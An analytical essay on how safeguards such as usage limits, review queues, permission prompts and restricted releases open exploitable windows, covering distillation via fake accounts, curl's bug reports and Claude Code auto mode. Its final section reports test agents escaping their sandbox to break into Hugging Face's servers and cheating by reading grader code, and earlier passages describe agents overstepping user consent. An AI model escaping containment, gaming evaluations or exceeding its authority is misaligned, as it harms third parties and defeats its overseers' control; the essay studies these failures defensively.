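Restricted release looks best when compared with Anthropic's alternatives in April. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone, attackers would have had the model before any company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. If it had kept the model to itself, software companies would have had less warning and made fewer repairs by the time GLM-5.3 arrived. The developer Willison, who was not among the trusted partners, found the risks credible and called extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off".

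Critics doubt both the results and the motives. Schneier's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* called the project a "fantastic PR move" and complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic withheld the details. Withholding them served the same purpose as an embargo, but it means outsiders have to trust the company's account of its own success.

Schneier also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. The later results for GLM-5.3 suggest that any such advantage was short-lived. However, the evidence favours Anthropic on writing exploits. The research group Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which measure this skill, and put Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend.

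Unequal access is a more serious objection. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing then had about 200 members, at most a thousandth of that number. The partners' patches protect many outsiders, but a hospital or town council that runs its own specialised software gets no help with flaws in that code, even though it will face the same attackers once an equally capable model is public.

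The named partners were also large American organisations, and two of them, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, compete with security firms that had no access. Anthropic, a private company, therefore decided who would be protected first and who would gain a commercial advantage. In April it suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to run such work.

The credits for using the model were worth up to 25 times as much as the donations to open-source security groups, even though many more flaws were soon being found than fixed. Anthropic has since arranged support for maintainers who have to sort through the reports, and it has made access cheaper. Once their credits ran out, partners paid $25 per million input tokens (the units of text that a model reads) for Mythos Preview, whereas Mythos 5.2 costs $8. The lower price helps small organisations pay to search for flaws,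 but they still need people who can write and test the fixes.

### The November pause on general release

Amodei announced a broader restriction on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that screen for harmful uses. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had found the classifiers "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

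The pause ends when the classifiers are good enough, so an attacker can't plan around a fixed date. But it binds only Anthropic, so if a competitor releases an equally capable model first, especially one with open weights, attackers won't need Anthropic's. Amodei's statement covers only general release, so Anthropic can still give new models to vetted users during the pause. Organisations without that access would then have to wait for the classifiers while other developers continued to catch up.

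## Usage limits per account and networks of false accounts

A developer can catch up with a leading AI model faster by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Z.ai distilled the cyber abilities of leading American models while developing GLM-5.3, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). Companies that sell access to a model usually limit how much each account can use it. These limits share out scarce computing power and also slow down anyone trying to copy the model, because distillation takes a lot of outputs.

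### What a usage limit controls

A usage limit restricts one account, but one company can hold many accounts. If each account is limited to 1,000 requests a day, a company with 1,000 accounts can make a million. How well the limit protects the model therefore depends on how much another account costs.

It also depends on how long each account lasts. If an account costs c to open and works for t days before the company closes it, each request costs the actor an extra

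c / (L × t)

Suppose an account costs $10, allows 1,000 requests a day and lasts 30 days. The limit then adds about $333 to the cost of a million requests. If the company closes each account after one day, the added cost rises to $10,000. If the price of an account also rises from $10 to $100, the added cost is $100,000. Lowering the limit would raise the cost too, but it would also restrict every honest customer.

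A usage limit per account opens an exploitable window if getting around it makes the activity harder to notice. One account sending a million requests in a day would stand out, whereas 1,000 accounts that each stay within the limit look more like ordinary customers. Often, though, a limit that somebody gets around has simply failed, and the company would have been no safer without it.

### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

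In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges (a request and the model's answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning and the grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding and operating a computer |
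| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

The average is about 667 exchanges per account, but it varied widely between companies. Anthropic says Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts. If that means between 200 and 999, Moonshot averaged between 3,400 and 17,000 exchanges per account, and the other two companies together averaged fewer than 600.

An average also can't show what a limit would have done. If all 24,000 accounts made about 667 exchanges each, a cap of 1,000 exchanges per account would have changed nothing. If 1,000 accounts made 15,000 each and the other 23,000 made about 43 each, the total would still be 16 million, but the same cap would have removed 14 million exchanges, at least until the operators spread the work more evenly. The announcement gives no start or end dates for the campaigns, so nobody can convert the figures into daily use either.

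Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China. The three companies got access through resellers, which run large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the distillation harder to detect. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security.

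Anthropic described companies getting around a regional ban and its detection systems, but it did not say that usage limits had failed. Its closest evidence about limits is its description of DeepSeek, which coordinated its accounts, apparently in part to get more requests through. The findings are good evidence that extra accounts were practical to open by the thousand, but they show little about how much the limits slowed anyone down.

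The campaigns also adapted quickly. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

### Other reports, and China's reply

Google also reported in February that it had disrupted distillation attempts, which used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract the reasoning abilities of its Gemini models, according to The Hacker News. Google added that such attacks don't typically put average users at risk, because they harm the companies that develop and provide the models.

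On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. A usage limit low enough to stop someone who sends four prompts would be unacceptable to ordinary customers. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the distillation campaign, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

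OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity to the first week of July, so the campaign lasted about three or four weeks. If OpenAI noticed it at the start, nearly all of that was response time. But the company may have found the earliest activity only later, in its records.

OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but published no technical evidence. Anthropic had described its evidence against Moonshot, which included account data that matched the public profiles of senior staff.

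The US government has made broader accusations. A White House memo in April described "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. It adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three companies Anthropic named, and describes a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations". At least one detail in the advisory is wrong. It says DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025.

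China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the allegations the day after the advisory came out. It said they had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a widely used, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Fudan University (2026) had similarly objected in May that American companies were presenting an accepted industry technique as theft. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment on the July campaign, but the article includes no reply.

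The ministry is right that distillation is a legitimate technique, and the accusers agree. Anthropic distils its own models to make smaller, cheaper ones, and the US agencies call distillation legitimate and useful. The accusers object to the use of false accounts and to access that the developers had refused, and defending distillation doesn't answer those objections. But the accusers also have their own interests. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and used its findings to argue for American export controls on advanced chips.

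### Finding the accounts that belong together

The natural remedy is to add up everything one actor does, as the US Treasury told banks to do with cash transactions in 1987. A bank usually knows who its customers are, whereas an AI company has to work out which accounts belong to the same actor.

Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts. In one of its examples, a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst is harmless from a single customer. But if hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow ability, somebody is probably collecting training data. The US agencies also recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and for subscriptions with an unusual amount of use. Some of the accused companies had bought subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

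eSecurity Planet points out that large business customers can produce some of the same signals. Heavy use alone therefore doesn't prove abuse, and a company also needs to compare payment details, network addresses and the content of requests for all its customers, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. People who share a university's network or an employer's payment card may also look like one actor.

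Identity checks make each new account take more work to open. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because these were the most common routes to fraudulent accounts. The extra work falls on students, researchers and small companies, who may have few other ways to get access. Checks at sign-up also do little to stop real people from opening accounts and then selling them. According to Johnson, security experts at Google and elsewhere say that Chinese companies buy thousands of individual accounts on black or grey markets.

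A campaign spread over several providers may look small to each of them, so companies have started to share information. Anthropic passes technical indicators to other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. OpenAI shared details of the July campaign with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which it also coordinates with Anthropic and Google. Sharing information can also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly flags a customer, several may turn that customer away, and it may be unclear who should correct the record.

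The US agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, to make the data less useful for training. Distillers may not notice this, so they are less likely to switch to another account than if they were banned. An honest customer under suspicion may not notice either, and could rely on a worse answer without any chance to complain.

### New defences and resold access in late 2026

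In October Anthropic reported that new defences had cut distillers' data harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. The defences restrict access to Claude's reasoning, the working it produces before a final answer, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

This approach makes each exchange less useful to a distiller, however many accounts the distiller has. If an exchange yields a tenth as much useful data, a distiller needs ten times as many exchanges to collect the same amount, and therefore ten times as many accounts under the same usage limit. Anthropic calls its evidence early, and it can presumably measure only the extraction it recognises. Distillers can still learn something from Claude's final answers.

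Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic puts the rate of false alarms below 0.1 percent, but that customers may have to pay for a legitimate request that the system blocks. If the rate applies to individual requests, the system would block fewer than 10,000 of every 10 million legitimate requests.

People who aren't training a model also buy resold access. The network of more than 20,000 accounts, for example, carried requests from unrelated customers alongside the distillation requests. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the accused companies used transfer stations partly to evade safeguards and to be harder to trace. Criminals planning cyberattacks could buy resold access for the same reasons.

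Banning such an attacker might only close a reseller's account, and the reseller could supply another. Better checks on accounts would therefore help against ordinary criminals as well as rival developers. They would not affect attackers who use open-weight models, since those attackers don't need an account.

### Limits that shut out the owner

Some limits let an outsider block the legitimate user. Many websites lock an account after several wrong passwords to stop people from guessing. If five wrong passwords trigger a 30-minute lock, anyone who knows a user's login name can lock that user out. In an online auction, a bidder could do this to a rival just before the end. The lock meets the three conditions for an exploitable window: the bidder can predict it, it binds only the rival, and it lasts until the auction is over.

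The site could instead count wrong passwords by the network address they come from. This would block the bidder and let the rival carry on. But a password thief who controls N addresses could make up to L wrong guesses from each, so the limit would again be N × L. Sites can reduce both problems by slowing down repeated guesses instead of locking the account, or by still letting the owner log in from a familiar device.

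A daily usage limit on an AI model protects a business from an enormous bill if someone steals its access key. But the thief can still use up the day's allowance, and then the business's own service stops working. Separate limits for each key reduce the damage if the business gives each of its services a different key.

### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

arXiv, the website where researchers share papers before peer review, introduced a limit for a different reason. AI tools had made papers much quicker to write, and the site's volunteer moderators couldn't keep up. Submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. From 1 October, each person may submit two papers a month, in any subject, a rule described as a "stopgap" by Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*.

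In October submissions rose to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The increase doesn't show that anybody evaded the limit, because the limit applies to each submitter, not to the total. For example, if 38,000 people submitted one paper each in September and 500 people submitted four each, the total would be 40,000. If the 500 obeyed the limit in October and submitted two each, but 41,000 other people submitted one, the total would rise to 42,000. Some increase was likely anyway, since submissions had been growing by nearly 3 percent a month on average.

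arXiv counts each paper against the submitter's limit, not every author's, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the limit by having different co-authors submit. That would weaken the limit, but the submitters would be real people using their own allowances, unlike a network of false accounts. To detect evasion, arXiv would have to compare the same authors' output before and after October and check who submitted their papers.

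False accounts are also harder to set up on arXiv than they used to be. Gault (2026) reports that new authors once needed only an academic email address, but since January 2026 they have needed an endorsement from an existing author. In May, arXiv also announced one-year bans for researchers who submit careless AI-written papers.

The time moderators spend on poor papers would test the limit better than the total number of submissions. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a fairly small share of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and delaying other people's work by days or weeks. If the limit works, those delays should get shorter even while submissions rise.

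The limit also burdens honest researchers. Avasthi (2026) objects that it ties how much science arXiv publishes to its volunteers' time, even though a researcher with AI tools and an automated laboratory can now get results in days instead of months. Rejected papers also count towards the limit. A researcher who works alone and finishes three good papers in October has to hold one back until November, while a member of a large collaboration can ask a colleague to submit the third.

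## Human review queues for security reports and AI agents' actions

arXiv's moderators work through a review queue, in which each paper waits until a person has checked it. Software projects handle reports of security flaws in much the same way, and many AI agents (models that carry out tasks by running commands) wait for a user's approval before they act. A queue protects people by putting someone who can say no between a request and its effects. It can also open a window in three ways:

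- harm continues while a case waits;
- a flood of other cases hides the important one;
- an approval covers something that changed after the review.

### How long a case waits

Suppose cases arrive at an average rate of λ a day and one reviewer can clear μ a day. The average time from a case's arrival to the end of its review is then

1 / (μ − λ)

With a reviewer who can clear 10 cases a day, the results are:

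| Arrivals per day | Average time in the system | Average number of cases in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Half a day | 4 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 days | 99 |
| 11 | No stable average | Grows by one a day |

The formula assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. It also assumes that the reviewer takes cases in order and never slows down. The result is a long-run average, which exists only if cases arrive more slowly than the reviewer can clear them. Reports that come in bursts wait longer than the formula predicts.

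Going from 8 to 9.5 cases a day is a 19 percent increase, but it quadruples the average time per case. In the timing condition (P > D + H + R), the wait is part of the hold, H, so a nearly full queue can give an attacker days that a slightly emptier one would not. Leaving a reviewer idle a fifth of the time keeps the average at half a day, though a manager may see the spare time as wasteful.

### Security reports at curl

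A handful of people handle security reports for curl, Daniel Stenberg's data-transfer tool. From 2019 the project ran a bug bounty, paying people who reported real flaws. In the first half of 2025 the project received about two reports a week. About 20 percent were careless AI output, or "slop", and only about 5 percent described real vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025).

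Stenberg tried milder measures first, according to LWN's report on one of his talks. A form asked reporters whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped only a little. curl therefore ended the bounty on 1 February 2026.

The number of reports fell at first, though some slop still arrived, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*. The project had also moved its reports from the platform HackerOne to GitHub, which Stenberg called a mistake in *curl security moves again* (2026). After curl returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards, it received more reports than ever, and they were much better. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that reports in April were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, with 15 to 16 percent confirmed as vulnerabilities.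 Almost every report showed signs of AI use.

Ending the bounty probably discouraged some people who were only after money, but it can't explain the whole improvement, because the Linux kernel's security list changed in the same way at about the same time. According to a comment by Willy Tarreau that Willison (2026) reproduced, the list went from two or three reports a week to about ten, with slop accounting for the increase, and then in early 2026 to between five and ten a day, most of them correct. Better AI tools are the most likely common cause.

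Better reports also mean more work, because for each genuine vulnerability the curl team has to write a patch, work out when the flaw first appeared, and prepare a public advisory. At two reports a week, with 5 percent genuine, the team would confirm a vulnerability about every ten weeks. By late May curl was getting more than one report a day, according to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). With 15 percent genuine, that is about one vulnerability a week. Reviewers can therefore clear fewer cases a day while more are arriving.

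The flood of reports doesn't seem to have hidden the worst flaw. On 15 September, a researcher at Anthropic reported a flaw that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. According to Stenberg, the team confirmed it within hours, brought the next release forward by two weeks and shipped the fix on 14 October. This is only one case, and if another serious report were still waiting for review, nobody would know about it yet.

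### Deliberate flooding and honest excess

An adversary could overload a review queue with false reports. If a reviewer can clear 10 reports a day and 8 honest ones arrive, adding 3 false ones a day makes the backlog grow by one report a day. A language model could write those 3 in minutes.

There is no sign that anyone did this to curl. The people who sent slop seem to have wanted a reward, and later reporters mostly described real faults. In November, for example, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once, at the project's request. Stenberg wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three others weren't bugs, and the last proposed a change that would have created the flaw it described.

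The mix of valid and invalid reports varies by platform. Submissions to Bugcrowd, which runs bounties for other companies, more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and most were false alarms or poor AI-generated findings, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April for similar reasons. At HackerOne, submissions rose 76 percent in the year to March while the valid share stayed at 25 percent, according to *Bug bounty businesses bombarded with AI slop*. Valid reports must therefore have risen by about 76 percent too. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Reports Disrupt Bug Bounty Programs* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the disruption to low-quality and fake reports, but that description no longer fitted curl when the entry appeared in May.

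The right remedy depends on why the queue is overloaded. A project can block a deliberate flooder or make flooding harder, but turning away honest reports leaves real flaws in the software. To keep up with honest reports, the project needs more people or less work per report. The Linux kernel's security team brought in more maintainers, but Tom's Hardware reported that in May Torvalds still found the team's list "almost entirely unmanageable", partly because of duplicates.

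Stenberg warned in April that attackers can also benefit from an excess of good-faith reports without sending any themselves, by finding the same flaws before projects fix them. Overload can break other safeguards too. Jeremy Stanley wrote that managing so many reports in private was causing accidents that ended embargoes early.

### The National Vulnerability Database

The US National Vulnerability Database lists flaws that are already public. Analysts at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) add details to each entry, such as the flaw's severity and the software it affects. An attacker can read the basic entry immediately, while defenders who rely on the database wait for the details.

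The backlog in NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) predates the AI-written reports of 2026. NIST acknowledged it in early 2024, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026). Submissions rose by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025. Harold Booth, a computer scientist at NIST, told a conference in April 2026 that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*. By 18 November, the year's new entries had passed 100,000, according to Abdullahi's *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (2026).

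Since 15 April, NIST has automatically added details only to entries that meet its priority criteria. The Hacker News (2026) reported that one criterion is the flaw's presence in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. If the backlog is growing anyway, this is better than taking entries in order of arrival. But a flaw can meet that criterion only after somebody has used it in an attack, which is too late to protect the first victims. Some of these flaws may qualify sooner under NIST's other criteria.

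### Closing the queue for a month

curl also tried shutting its queue. In Stenberg (2026), *curl summer of bliss*, the project announced on 15 June that it would accept no vulnerability reports from midnight on 1 July until 9 am on 3 August. This met all three conditions for an exploitable window. Anyone could read the dates, the pause restricted honest reporters but not attackers, and it lasted more than 33 days. If someone had found September's serious flaw on 1 July, the team would have left the report for a month instead of confirming it within hours.

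No emergency is known to have followed the pause. When it ended, Stenberg (2026) wrote that nobody could yet tell whether attackers had gained an advantage, but that he would be surprised if they had. The project kept supporting its paying customers throughout. Researchers do not seem to have saved up their findings. In the first week after reopening, curl received seven reports, one of them a confirmed low-severity vulnerability, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*.

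In May, Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on security reports and worried about his colleagues' health. The pause let the maintainers rest and catch up on other work. The queue formula doesn't account for fatigue, and a small team may clear more reports over a year if it stops for a month. A less predictable pause would have been harder for attackers to plan around, but it would also have given reporters no warning.

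### Handling minor flaws in public

Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public. Only reports of flaws at the two higher levels stay private. Over the last few years, the team could quickly tell that more than 90 percent of submissions fell below those levels, so the private queue should become much shorter.

Stenberg doesn't expect each report to take less work, but he hopes more people will share the work. He admits that attackers get a "slightly longer window of opportunity". curl usually publishes a release about every eight weeks, so a flaw reported the day after a release could be public for nearly eight weeks before most users can get the fix. The project accepts this because the flaws are minor.

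The change relies on getting the severity right at the start. Stenberg thinks researchers are very unlikely to understate a flaw, because nearly all of them overstate. But two minor flaws can sometimes combine into a serious attack, as in Dirty Frag.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

People who use AI agents can also face a review queue. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. These prompts help prevent the agent from misunderstanding instructions, taking too much initiative or following malicious instructions planted in something it reads. But they also interrupt the user dozens or hundreds of times a day, which can lead to approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

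Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 percent. Neither figure proves inattention, because most commands are safe and a careful person would approve them too. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude showed them before starting work, which suggests they think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones. They may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking the design.

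In one experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6 percent) refused it. About 17 percent refused when the command appeared early in the session, but only about 5 percent did after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop may be because people who click quickly see more prompts, and so make up more of the later group.

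Mistakes in the test environment had no consequences for the testers, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own code. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that its automatic replacement was better. Even so, 13.6 percent is so low that users would have to be several times more alert in real work for the prompts to stop most dangerous commands.

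When approval fatigue leads a user to approve every prompt, the safeguard has failed, but this alone leaves the user no less protected than having no prompts at all. Approval fatigue creates an exploitable window if a company leaves out other checks because a person approves each step. It can also create one if routine prompts use up the attention that the user would have given to a rare and important one.

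### Replacements for constant approval

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews most of the agent's riskier actions. The agent can read files and edit those in its project without this review, because the user can undo the edits. The reviewing model first runs a fast check that flags anything doubtful, then a slower check that examines only the flagged actions.

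In tests, adding the second stage reduced interruptions but increased the share of dangerous actions missed. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff, the first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5 percent, and both together blocked 0.4 percent. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far, the first stage alone missed 6.6 percent, and both together missed 17 percent. Anthropic said auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every command.

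Few people seem to be that careful. In the August experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent. The testers refused only six of the commands it allowed, so adding a human check on every command would have raised the total only to 943.

Data from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for risky work. OpenAI's agent Codex has a similar automatic reviewer.

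If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Users did worse as reviewers in the experiment, but a user who sees a prompt after a series of blocks has more reason to read it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his own coding but personally checks what Claude writes when it reviews other people's work.

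### The gap between check and use

An approval is reliable only to the extent that what happens later matches what the reviewer saw. Suppose that at 10:00 someone approves a script that deletes everything in a folder of temporary files. At 10:05 a colleague saves a report there, and at 10:10 the script deletes it. The reviewer made no mistake, but the report was lost because of what security engineers call a gap between time of check and time of use.

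Standing approvals make the gap much longer. A user who tells Claude Code to allow every Python command has approved programs that nobody has written yet. Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had at some point either told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands or turned the prompts off altogether. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these approvals, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

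Automatic reviewers can also interpret an approval too broadly. In most of the missed cases Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

One remedy is to tie each approval to the exact content, using a digital fingerprint that changes if a single character does. If the agent edits the script, the approval lapses. But then even trivial edits need new approvals. An agent that revises a script five times would ask for approval six times instead of once, which brings back approval fatigue. The fingerprint also wouldn't have saved the colleague's report, because the script hadn't changed.

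A reviewer therefore sometimes has to check the circumstances just before the action. Auto mode checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it, and checks whether code is going to a public or private destination. Exact approvals make sense only for irreversible actions, where an extra prompt is worth the interruption.

### Deciding whom to review first

A priority rule can shorten the wait for urgent cases without adding reviewers. Suppose a tenth of the cases are urgent for the reviewer who clears 10 cases a day and receives 9.5. If the reviewer always picks urgent cases first when choosing the next case, the average time an urgent case spends in the system falls from two days to about five hours, while the average for other cases rises only to about 2.2 days.

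This works only if the reviewer can recognise the urgent cases. Bounties tend to pay more for serious flaws, so people exaggerate, and Stenberg said in his talk that every report was labelled critical. If everyone claims priority, everyone waits two days on average again.

Bugcrowd recommends ranking people by their record instead, and limits how many reports new researchers can submit. A good record is harder to fake than a label. But Stenberg says most reports to a project like curl come from first-time reporters, so this rule would delay many useful reports. A patient adversary could also build a good record before abusing it.

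### Submission fees and automatic triage

A fee for each report would discourage people who send many poor ones in the hope of a reward. If a bounty pays $500 and 5 percent of someone's reports are valid, each report earns that person $25 on average, so any fee above $25 would make sending them unprofitable. The project could refund the fee for valid reports, or for any report made in good faith.

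Even a refundable fee might put off a student or volunteer who isn't sure that a flaw is real, and some people would publish or sell the flaw instead. The fee would also do little against a deliberate flooder. At $25 each, the three extra reports a day in the earlier example would cost $75 a day, which is cheap for a criminal who profits from the delay. Ending rewards, as curl did, also removes the incentive to send junk, without charging anybody, but it too does little against an adversary who never wanted the reward.

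Automatic triage uses software to sort or reject reports before a person reads them. HackerOne launched such a tool in 2025, according to *AI slop and fake reports are exhausting some security bug bounties*. Mozilla chose not to filter reports with AI because the filter might reject a legitimate one. Mozilla also had less to gain from a filter, since fewer than a tenth of its reports were invalid.

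The fault Mozilla feared, that a filter would reject real vulnerabilities, is easy to underestimate. If 150 of 1,000 reports describe real vulnerabilities and a filter wrongly rejects 4 percent of those, six real flaws leave the queue. The project may not look at them again unless the reporter objects or someone else finds them, whereas a report in a backlog may still reach a person. It is safer to let the software set the order of review and have people check a random sample of the reports it would have rejected, which also shows how often it is wrong.

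## Safety tests that run AI models with fewer safeguards

Developers sometimes switch safeguards off to find out what an AI model can do without them. A publicly available model refuses many dangerous requests, and classifiers block others. If a tester asks the model to break into a computer and it refuses, the tester learns that the refusal works, but not whether the model could have broken in.

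Suppose a model can complete 60 of 100 hacking tasks but refuses half of all such requests, regardless of difficulty. If it is tested with refusals on, it scores about 30. The developer may then choose safeguards suited to a weaker model, even though an attacker who gets around the refusals can use this model to complete 60 of the tasks.

OpenAI and Anthropic therefore run hacking tests without the classifiers that screen their public products. In its first account of the July 2026 incident described below, OpenAI (2026) said it had also reduced the models' refusals because it wanted to estimate "maximal cyber capabilities". Such a test is itself a safeguard, since the results help a developer decide what protections a model needs before release, but it removes other safeguards while it runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*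 (2026), this "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI agent attacks a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents escaped their isolated environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to their tasks. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

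The dates come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym test take control of an internal software service |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the test, but they advise that it need not stop |
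| 5–6 July | After the service fails, OpenAI takes it offline and adds fixes |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI starts an investigation, and staff begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the link to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
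| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the models and datasets its users share.

The intrusion didn't raise the agents' scores. Most of them had already gotten the correct answer by cheating, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They had read ExploitGym's public code, which also checks whether an agent found the answer in the intended way, and many kept attacking to pass this check, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't include.

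### An 11-day delay

The alert on 19 July came 11 days after the agents regained internet access and eight days after they first broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected the intrusion within five days, based on its Thursday disclosure, which dated the detection to "earlier this week". On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

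The timing condition (P > D + H + R) was not met. The agents needed about three days to get from the internet into Hugging Face's systems (P). Detection (D) took 11 days, and the first containment measures (R) took about one more. No rule delayed the response, so H was zero, and OpenAI needed about 12 days in total.

In June, the alert came one day after the agents took control of the internal service, but OpenAI didn't take the service offline for another eight days. If OpenAI had detected the July activity as fast as it detected June's, and responded as fast as it did in July, detection and response would have taken only two days and could have prevented the intrusion.

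During a hacking test, staff also have an innocent explanation for an alarm, because the test is supposed to produce attacks. On 27 June the responders traced the suspicious activity to ExploitGym, which may have made it less alarming to them, and let the run continue. The other team's observations from late May didn't help either, because the leaders who handled the July failure didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. OpenAI has acknowledged that some of the early signs could have led to a faster response.

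When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their guardrails blocked the work because it involved malware, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Hugging Face turned to GLM, the open-weight model from Z.ai. For a time, the attacking agents had fewer safeguards than the models available to the defenders. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to its programme for vetted security teams.

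### Which safeguards did the test have to remove?

To measure what a model can do, testers have to stop it from refusing and stop classifiers from blocking it. They can still monitor it, because a monitor that only alerts staff doesn't change the score unless somebody ends the run.

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. It used them on many training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though this may be too optimistic because the company improved its monitors with the incident in mind. OpenAI could have avoided this part of the window by monitoring the tests, which would have used more computing power without reducing what it learned about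 the model.

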